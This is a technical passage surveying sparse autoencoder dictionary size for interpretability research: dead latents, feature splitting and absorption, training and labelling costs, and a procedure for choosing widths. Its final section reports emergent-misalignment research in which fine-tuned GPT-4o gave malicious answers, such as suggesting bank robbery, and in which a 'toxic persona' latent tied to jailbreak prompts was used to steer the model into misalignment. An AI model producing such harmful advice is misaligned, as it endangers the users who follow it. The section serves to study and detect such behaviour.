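### Dead latents

Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents was eight times larger than its dictionary of 4 million, but had only about four times as many live latents because so many had died. Size alone probably didn't cause this, since Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead latents in a dictionary of 16 million with their own training method.

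*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces much of the problem of dead latents to the average activation. With identical settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2, but over 70% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

Before training, each encoder row $e_i$ points in a random direction and the offsets are zero. If $\mu$ is the mean activation, the input to latent $i$ has two parts:

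$$e_i \cdot x = e_i \cdot \mu + e_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same on every token, and only the second varies with the text. If $\mu$ is large compared with the variation around it, an encoder row that points away from $\mu$ gives a negative value on every token. The latent is then never active, so it receives no gradient to update its encoder row.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity as $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. Over 100,000 tokens, the predicted share of latents that start out dead for this reason is

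$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\gamma = 1$ this is about one latent in 100,000. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39%.

TopK worsens the problem because it selects the same few latents, those whose rows align best with $\mu$, on every token. As $\gamma$ grows, the share of latents that start out dead approaches $1 - k/n$. With $k = 32$ and $n = 131{,}072$, that would be 99.98%. If $k$ stays the same, this limit rises with dictionary size. Training can revive some of these latents, but at high $\gamma$ this takes far too long.

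The remedy is to subtract the mean activation before training. On AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of latents that started out dead from 98% to under 5%. On ESM3, another protein model, an SAE trained this way recovered more biological concepts than an ordinary SAE with four times as many latents.

Dead latents are easier to avoid in language models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without any on every language model they tried. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint, using an extra loss term like Gao and colleagues' to revive them. That term adds only about 10% to training compute.

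Dead latents can still become more common when very few latents are active per sample. On artificial data with an average of 15 active latents per sample, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw dead latents increase in BatchTopK SAEs, and increase more in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. Many of the latents counted as dead were still active occasionally, but too rarely to pass the test for being alive.

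### Many latents for one feature

Live latents can also be redundant. Some features vary along several dimensions, although this section has so far treated each feature as a single direction that needs one latent. For example, a model may arrange the days of the week in a circle. Researchers call such a feature a manifold, and an SAE can cover it with a few latents or a great many.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing $n$ latents among features. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $m_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

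$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(m_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i = n$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that feature. When every feature is a single direction, a second latent for the same feature gains nothing. The best solution is to give one latent to each of the $n$ most common features, which fits what Templeton and colleagues saw.

Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle, a simple manifold, and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, each covering a shorter arc. If a circular feature occurs often enough, a new latent may reduce the total loss more by dividing the circle further than by representing a rare feature that has no latent yet.

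To see when this happens, suppose that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, and that the loss on each feature falls as $m^{-b}$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $n$. If $b$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$n^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$$

For example, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found only fivefold. In one simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

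Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. They estimate $a$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope latents are active. But this estimate is doubtful, because those frequencies scaled as rank to the power of −0.57 to −0.74, which would make $a$ negative by their own definition. They measured $b$ at about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. When the feature also varied in strength, which is more realistic, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension.

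Their check on real SAEs is mildly reassuring. If many latents shared a manifold, their decoder directions should be nearly parallel, but in some Gemma Scope SAEs only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE they examined more closely, which had 262,000 latents, those neighbours were all dead. These SAEs therefore probably don't waste latents in this way on a large scale, though the test wouldn't detect latents spread more widely over a manifold.

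A larger dictionary can also replace one latent with several narrower ones (splitting), which changes what an attribution to any one latent means. The next section covers splitting.

### Available sizes

Many researchers don't train their own SAEs, so their choice of dictionary size depends on what others have released. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

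Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, at target sparsity levels of 10 and 100. Four layers in each model also have SAEs with 64,000 latents and, for the residual stream only, one million. The target sparsity levels at those four layers are 10, 50 and 150. Researchers can therefore compare all four sizes only in the residual stream at those layers.

In the 1B model, larger SAEs reconstructed activations better, and their scores on an automated test of latent descriptions hardly changed. Neither result shows that a larger dictionary gives better attributions.

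### What a larger dictionary costs

An SAE has two matrices with $n \times d$ entries each, so it has about $2nd$ parameters. The table at the end of this subsection shows the resources needed for three dictionary sizes at $d = 3{,}072$, an activation dimension found in models with around 3 billion parameters. The smallest dictionary has $4d$ latents.

Training compute grows faster than $n$. The encoder must compare each activation with all $n$ of its rows to find the active latents, so the work per token is proportional to $n$. The remaining steps involve only the active latents. Gao and colleagues used this to reduce total compute by a factor of up to six, after which the encoder accounted for the largest share. They still had to split their largest SAE into 512 parts to train it.

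Larger SAEs also take more text to train. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to level off grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so total training compute grew as about $n^{1.65}$. Gao and colleagues point out that the number of tokens can't keep growing more slowly than $n$ indefinitely, because each latent would eventually see too few relevant tokens to learn from. Templeton and colleagues argue that if learning a latent takes a fixed number of examples, the amount of text should grow in proportion to $n$. The training figures in the table may therefore be too low for the largest dictionary.

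Labelling latents has become cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents automatically would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. These estimates use 2024 API prices, so they are only a rough guide to current costs.

Checking the labels can cost more than writing them. In simulation scoring, a language model reads a label and predicts how active the latent will be on each token, and the researcher compares these predictions with the true values. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports a cost of $931 for 100,000 latents with a scorer called Jev, compared with an estimated $3,600 for an earlier method using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a rougher check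 that compares text embeddings and costs about $50 per 100,000 latents.

Low-compute checks of explanations are riskier for large dictionaries, because their latents tend to be more specific. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score, because the scoring method hardly penalised false positives. An attribution based on that explanation would be too general.

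Storage depends on $k$, the number of latents active on each token, rather than on dictionary size. A researcher who wants to search a corpus for a latent needs to save only the active latents on each token. With four bytes for each latent's index and two for its value, 32 active latents take 192 bytes. The original activation would take 6,144 bytes at two bytes per dimension.

| Cost at $d = 3{,}072$ | $n = 12{,}288$ | $n = 131{,}072$ | $n = 2{,}097{,}152$ |
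|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 75 million | 805 million | 12.9 billion |
| Memory for training, at 16 bytes per parameter | 1.2 GB | 12.9 GB | 206 GB |
| Encoder multiplications per token | 38 million | 403 million | 6.4 billion |
| Training tokens, relative to the smallest | 1 | 4.7 | 28 |
| Training compute, relative to the smallest | 1 | 50 | 4,800 |
| Labels from Llama 3.1 | $11 | $110 | $1,800 |
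| Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $70 | $740 | $11,900 |
| Simulation scoring with Jev | $110 | $1,200 | $19,500 |
| Simulation scoring, earlier estimate | $440 | $4,700 | $75,000 |
| Stored activations for a billion tokens, $k = 32$ | 192 GB | 192 GB | 192 GB |

The memory row covers 32-bit copies of the weights, their gradients and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. It excludes the language model and the batch of activations.

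Researchers can avoid much of the labelling by computing attribution scores first and labelling only the latents that score highly. They might then need only a few dozen labels per response, even with a dictionary of 2 million latents. This works for a handful of responses, but searching for latents by description requires labels for the whole dictionary.

### The cost of scoring a response

Testing all $n$ latents by ablation takes $n$ runs of the model. Inactive latents can't be skipped, because replacing an inactive latent's value with its average can change the response. At 50 runs per second, this would take about four minutes for 12,288 latents and nearly 12 hours for 2,097,152.

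Setting values to zero takes less compute, because it has no effect on latents that are already inactive, so they need no run. Templeton and colleagues did this with one run for each active latent at each position. A 100-token passage with 32 active latents per token takes 3,200 runs, regardless of $n$.

A gradient-based estimate replaces all these runs with one backward pass, followed by a dot product between the gradient and each of the $n$ decoder directions. For the largest dictionary in the table, the dot products take 6.4 billion multiplications per token. A model with 3 billion parameters needs roughly 3 billion for one forward pass, so scoring every latent takes about as much computation as two extra forward passes. In their case studies, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between such estimates and the effects of ablation, which is high enough to shortlist latents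 for testing.

Attribution to training data may require a score for every latent on every training example, so the amount of computation grows with the number of latents. One method covered later reduces 12,288 latents to 75 before computing influence.

### Picking a size

The rarity of the relevant concept gives a first estimate of $n$. If the concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens, a dictionary with 131,072 latents has a reasonable chance of including it, as long as few latents are dead. If it occurs once in 10 million tokens, even 2 million latents will probably be too few. Training a smaller SAE on text where the concept is more common may then work better than training a huge general one, assuming that coverage depends on the concept's frequency in the SAE's own training data. If the concept is unknown, it makes sense to start with the largest available SAE that has labels and compare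 its results with those from a smaller one.

Before computing any scores, the researcher should replace the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction and check whether the model still gives the response. If it doesn't, the active latents are missing something that the response depends on. Trying a higher $k$ first usually takes less compute, because the error falls slowly as the dictionary grows.

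## How the number of latents changes what each one means

A larger dictionary contains some new latents and some narrower versions of latents from a smaller one. Some general latents also stop activating on certain inputs that fit their labels. The same cause can therefore receive one large score in a small dictionary and several small scores, under different labels, in a large one.

### Splitting

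Bricken and colleagues described splitting in their 2023 study of a small language model. One of their SAEs had a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64, one for digits in base64, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simpler case in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. One latent was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with an uppercase "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier for "starts with L" on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever adding a latent raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.

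Splitting can reduce the training loss even when the new latents add no information. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. An SAE with nine latents could have one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active at a time.

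For example, suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both have strength 1. Two separate latents add $1 + 1 = 2$ to the sparsity penalty. A single "blue square" latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, so it adds only about 1.41. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but using one latent instead of two leaves room for another among the $k$ active latents, which can reduce the error elsewhere.

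### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the general latent still exists and looks normal on most examples. In a layer 3 SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activated instead.

Latent 1085 had also taken over the spelling information. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, which Chanin and colleagues estimated with a linear probe. That is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. On a prompt asking for the first letter of "short", ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect of any latent. The effect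 largely disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before ablating it.

An attribution for this prompt would credit a latent labelled "short" and give the "starts with S" latent a score of zero. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the spelling of this word and did not use a general feature for the letter S.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case. Let $f_1$ be the general feature ("starts with S") and $f_2$ the specific one ("short"), with perpendicular directions of length 1. Feature 2 is only present when feature 1 is. Two latents have these encoder rows and decoder directions:

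$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

Here $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). When both features are present, the latents have values of $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is exact for any $\delta$, so absorption doesn't increase the error. The average sparsity penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is

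$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is. If the general feature is present on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%, full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets $d_2$ grow longer than 1. If the SAE keeps every decoder direction at length 1, as many do, the penalty falls to about 0.27 instead, so absorption still pays.

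Absorption can also be partial. In one artificial dataset, 95% of the specific feature's appearances coincided with the general feature. When both were present, the general latent had a value of 0.67 instead of 1. An attribution would understate the general latent's role, and the error would be hard to notice because the latent is still active.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains splitting and absorption as two ways of meeting the same condition. In a dictionary that minimises the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty, if one latent is active only when another is, the two must have the same direction. This rules out having both a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that is active on every dog. Splitting replaces the "dog" latent with one for each breed, while absorption keeps it but limits it to dogs whose breed has no latent of its own.

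Dorrell tested a weaker form of this condition on 3,700 latents of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. On the web text used to train the SAE, none of the roughly 14 million pairs violated it. On French and German Wikipedia and on code, some pairs did, and one latent was active only within the range of another. The way latents divide a concept can therefore change on text unlike the SAE's training data.

### How absorption changes with width

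Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on the first-letter task. They looked for tokens where the probe identified the letter correctly but none of the main latents for that letter activated. They counted such a token as a case of absorption if one other latent had a much larger ablation effect than the rest and a direction at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

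"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate was higher with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active per token. The paper's measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to cover those cases and compared over 200 SAEs of seven designs. They trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Another of their tests, similar to the classifier repair by Marks and colleagues, sets a fixed number of latents (usually 20) to zero and measures how well this removes a misleading correlation, such as the one between gender and profession. The table shows the trends on Gemma-2-2B as the dictionary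 grows.

| Measure | Most designs | Matryoshka SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance when using the reconstruction | improves | improves |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | improves | improves |
| Absorption | worsens | worsens slightly |
| Removing a misleading correlation | worsens | generally improves |

The first two rows favor the largest dictionary, but the last row is closer to what attribution requires, because its test succeeds only if a few latents contain most of a concept. Larger dictionaries did worse on this test even when Karvonen and colleagues varied how many latents they removed, so removing a fixed number doesn't explain the result.

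Undertraining might explain part of the effect of dictionary size, because every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens and larger dictionaries probably need more. The tests also cover only a few concepts with labelled data.

### Stitching dictionaries together

To measure how much of a larger SAE's dictionary is new, Leask and colleagues added its latents to a smaller SAE trained on the same layer, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added latent duplicates it, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

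Testing every combination would take too long, so the cosine similarity between decoder directions served as a shortcut. For GPT-2 Small, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. The other 879 mostly represented information that the smaller SAE already captured.

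One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was not, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. So the smaller SAE had left out some information, and no grouping of its latents would recover a "make sure" latent.

Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller SAE instead of being added to it. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two SAEs whenever their similarity exceeded the threshold, then replaced the smaller SAE's latents in each connected group with the larger SAE's latents from the same group. This usually reduced both the error and the number of active latents. Some groups showed ordinary splitting, but in others a single latent from the larger SAE, such as the "blue square" latent,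 resembled several from the smaller one.

Leask and colleagues studied these combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent SAE. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke an "Albert Einstein" latent into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

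The meta-SAE's latents closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. A large score for "Einstein" in the large dictionary might therefore appear as separate scores for "scientist" and "German" in the small one, and both could describe the same computation. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, which means that many latents in the large dictionary must contain information that is missing from their parts.

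Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, and doesn't include SAEs with millions of latents.

### The same size, trained twice

The random seed, as well as dictionary size, affects which latents an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents, and they saw the same kind of disagreement in three language models, two datasets and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs were the less stable kind even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as the list of features the model uses.

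Latents that score highly in an attribution are probably more likely to reappear after retraining than a random sample from such a dictionary, most of which would have no counterpart. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each latent would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

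Unstable latents can still reflect a real feature. In artificial data where a feature occupied several dimensions, Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the same subspace but divided it into different latents. Attributions from two such SAEs might then disagree on every latent in that subspace but agree on the total. Researchers can't tell from good reconstruction whether unstable latents reflect a shared subspace, because Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs can reconstruct about equally well with few latents in common.

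### Does the number of features converge?

Dorrell shows that the standard training objective gives no general reason to expect latents to stop splitting as the dictionary grows. With enough latents, there is an optimal dictionary that gives every data point its own latent, a result that goes back to work by Bach, Mairal and Ponce in 2008. A researcher therefore can't assume that enlarging the dictionary will eventually produce a stable set of latents.

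The argument is short. Suppose an SAE reconstructs an activation with two latents, $z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$, whose directions have length 1. By the triangle inequality,

$$z_1 + z_2 \;\ge\; \|z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2\|$$

The left side is the sparsity penalty for the two latents, and the right side is the penalty for one latent that points in the direction of their reconstruction. If the two latents point in different directions, the single latent has a strictly lower penalty, so an SAE with spare latents lowers its loss by adding it.

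Data points can share a latent if they lie on the same ray from the constant vector $b$. Points within a distance $\lambda$ of $b$ don't need one. When Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged in a cross, only four latents were active, one for each arm. Activations from real text presumably lie on far more rays, so this limit would do little in practice to keep the number of active latents small.

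However, the proof concerns an ideal dictionary whose latent values can be set freely for each data point. A real SAE computes them with its encoder, and training may not find the optimum. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 ReLU SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, many of them in general-specific pairs. In theory, the best dictionary for such a pair merges the two features into one latent. None of the SAEs did this, and none recovered all the features.

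The trained SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents didn't match any feature, and the density of active units was 10 to 28 times the true value. Splitting appeared only when Plascencia doubled the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents, and then in 5 of 20 runs. The optimum is therefore a poor guide to what this kind of SAE learns, although absorption in language models shows that some of its predictions hold for trained SAEs.

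*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) gives more hopeful evidence from toy networks with 64 hidden neurons. The networks learned three tasks, each of which was to decide whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents. With a sparsity coefficient of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept rising, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

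Their number isn't a simple count of latents. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of all activation, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four equally active latents give $F = 4$, but four latents with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give only about 1.2. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 active latents amounted to 5,600 effective features. $F$ could therefore level off while a dictionary kept gaining rare latents, and those may be the ones an attribution needs.

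The parity tasks also have few features to find. So far, there is no clear sign of a similar plateau in language models. In Leask and colleagues' experiments, reconstruction error was still falling between 49,152 and 98,304 latents, and Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary still lacked latents for many London boroughs. Raising the sparsity penalty until the count levels off may not help, since Chanin and colleagues saw more splitting and absorption in sparser SAEs. For now, it is safer to treat dictionary size as a choice of resolution than to look for a correct value.

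### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE learns general and specific latents together by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. It orders its latents and chooses several cut-off points $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < n$. At each cut-off $m$, it reconstructs the activation from the first $m$ latents alone, giving $\hat{x}_m$. Training then minimises the sum of the errors:

$$\sum_m \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

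This discourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first latents and "short" comes later. If the "starts with S" latent didn't activate on "short", the smallest dictionary would lose the "starts with S" information, because it doesn't include the "short" latent, and the error at the first cut-off would rise.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and were best at removing misleading correlations on Gemma-2-2B, and their advantage grew with dictionary size. They reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and often lost their advantage with more than 200 active latents per token. On Pythia-160M, they were no better at removing misleading correlations, which the researchers suspect is because the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

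Training with several reconstructions takes extra compute, and nesting doesn't make latents reproducible. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to make them reproducible by training a 65,000-latent SAE repeatedly. After each round, they kept the smallest set of general latents that accounted for 90% of the total attribution to the model's next-token loss. They froze the encoder rows of those latents and retrained everything else.

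After seven rounds, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. Reusing their encoder rows improved several benchmark scores and gave SAEs with different sparsity levels a common set of units, which would make their attributions easier to compare. But this took seven training runs. Copying the encoder rows from one round to the next also makes survival more likely, so survival doesn't show that independent runs would find the same 197 latents.

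### MetaSAEs

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses a meta-SAE during training instead of afterwards. The meta-SAE tries to rebuild each decoder direction $d_i$ from a small set of shared parts, and the main SAE pays a penalty when it succeeds:

$$\frac{\lambda_2}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction, $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\sigma^2$ sets how close a reconstruction must be to be penalized. The penalty pushes the main SAE away from latents that are combinations of shared parts.

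On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents, this reduced the average correlation between latents being active by 7.5%. Scores on a test of latent descriptions rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, though only 51.6% of matched latents improved. However, the squared reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%, and using the reconstruction increased the model's next-token loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE. Early results on Gemma 2 9B were similar, but the SAEs had not finished training.

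The method can also divide latents further. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the new SAE had separate latents for its meanings in "too hot" and "me too". This helps if an attribution depends on the difference between these meanings. But the narrower latents were harder to describe accurately, scoring 0.681 and 0.174 on the description test, compared with 0.727 for the original. With a very strong penalty, latents became more correlated instead of less. The gains so far seem too small to justify replacing an available Matryoshka SAE, although Levinson didn't compare the two.

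### What splitting does to scores

Suppose a researcher averages each latent's score over many responses. In a small dictionary, a latent for medical advice averages 0.60, and an unrelated latent for bullet points averages 0.15. In a larger dictionary, the medical latent has split into six, for topics such as drug doses and diets. Each scores 0.60 on a sixth of the responses and zero on the rest, so each averages 0.10, which is lower than the bullet-point latent's 0.15.

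| | Small dictionary | Large dictionary | Large dictionary, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.60 | 0.10 for each of six latents | 0.60 |
| Bullet points | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Highest-ranked cause | medical advice | bullet points | medical advice |

With a cut-off of 0.12, the researcher would discard every medical latent and conclude that the formatting was responsible. Adding the six medical latents' scores restores the original 0.60. On any single response, the ranking would be correct without grouping, because the one active medical latent still scores 0.60. Splitting therefore does the most harm when researchers average over varied examples.

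Scores that multiply a latent's activation by the effect of its decoder direction can be summed across a group, because they add up exactly. The effects of ablating latents one at a time may not add up, because removing several at once can change the model's behavior differently. Ablating the whole group in one run is therefore a better way to measure its combined effect. Checking the signs of the individual effects also helps, because the sum may be close to zero if half the group strongly raises the probability of the response and half strongly lowers it.

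Absorption is harder to correct. If a general latent would score 0.60 on every response but doesn't activate on a fifth of them, its average falls to 0.48, and the missing 0.12 goes to more specific latents. Grouping latents by decoder similarity may not find these specific ones. Latent 1085, for example, had a similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, far below any sensible threshold.

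A probe can find these latents if the researcher has labelled examples of the general concept. Karvonen and colleagues multiply each latent's activation by the similarity between its decoder direction and the probe direction. This measures how much of the concept the latent adds, so a strongly active latent like 1085 scores high despite its low similarity. But the probe only identifies these latents. A researcher shouldn't move all their credit to the general concept, because "short" may also affect the response in other ways.

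### Which documents cause splitting?

If splitting depends on the SAE's training data, influence functions might identify the documents responsible. One researcher tried this in a small project on a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. The researcher used the SAE's weights in the influence formula, not the language model's, and used documents from the Pile as the SAE's training data.

The first test covered 20 latents. For each one, the researcher compared the 200 most influential documents out of 10,000 with the 200 on which the latent was most active. The average overlap, measured as the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.468. This means the lists shared about 128 documents, compared with about four expected by chance. But some overlap was likely because the researcher had also used the top-activating documents to define the quantity whose influence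 they were measuring.

The second test, which covered 50 pairs of latents and 1,000 documents, avoided this problem by measuring each document's influence on the decoder similarity of the two latents in a pair. The researcher expected both latents to be active on the same tokens in documents that increased the similarity, which would push the pair towards merging, and on different tokens in documents that reduced it, which would push the pair apart. A few pairs fitted this pattern, but the results as a whole didn't support it.

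The project didn't retrain an SAE without the selected documents, so even the clear examples don't establish a cause. It did show that grouping latents by label can mislead. One latent's published label described the letter "t" after an apostrophe and another's described negative sentiment, but both responded to words like "can't".

### Choosing a width

The following procedure tests whether an attribution depends on the choice of dictionary.

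1. **Fix $k$.** Sparsity also affects splitting and absorption, so use the same layer, training text and number of active latents throughout. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.
2. **Compare two or three widths.** Sizes about four times apart, such as 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 latents, should be far enough apart to reveal splitting. Score the same responses with each SAE.
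3. **Group related latents before looking at the scores.** Link each latent in the larger SAEs to similar ones in the smallest, then check that they are active on related text. Choose the similarity threshold for each model. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 Small but 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B. Leave novel latents on their own or group them with each other.
4. **Add up the scores in each group.** Large groups can reach high totals by chance, so compare them with random groups of the same size. If a general latent is silent where it should be active, use a probe to look for absorption.
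5. **Repeat with a second seed.** Train another SAE with the same settings at the preferred width and compare the groups, not the individual latents. A cause that appears under only one seed needs stronger evidence from ablation.
6. **Choose the smallest width that gives the same leading groups as the next one up.** If a larger dictionary adds an important novel latent, use the larger one. If the leading groups keep changing, report the results for each width instead of choosing the one that gives the clearest story.

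## Attributing a test response to latents

After choosing an SAE, a researcher scores its latents on the response that needs explaining. A method Dupre la Tour and Mossing published in December 2025 scores about 2 million latents with one backward pass per response. They developed it to overcome the limits of an earlier OpenAI method, which ranked latents by how much fine-tuning changed their activations.

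### Emergent misalignment

The earlier method came from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on bad advice has the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, then tested each model on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned behaviour. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the list from a model trained on incorrect car advice included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect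 answers also caused emergent misalignment, even though the model received only a score for each answer and had no examples to imitate.

### Ranking latents by change in activation

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before any chat training. The SAE had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active per token. Steering with every latent would have taken too much compute, so they narrowed the list in stages.

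1. They averaged each latent's activation over the 44 prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increase.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, using a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest one that left no more than 10% of responses incoherent. They then selected the ten latents with the strongest effects.

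The most effective latent, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that told the model to adopt a transgressive persona. Several others responded to sarcasm or satire. Adding any of the ten directions made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made misaligned models behave better.

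Their explanation is that GPT-4o learns many personas during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those that would give such advice. In support of this, adding the toxic persona direction to the original model lowered its loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. The latent's activation also served as an early warning, rising when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect and the misalignment score was still zero.

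However, each fine-tuned model had its own mix of bad behaviours, and steering with a single latent did not reproduce any of these mixes. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did produce more factual errors.

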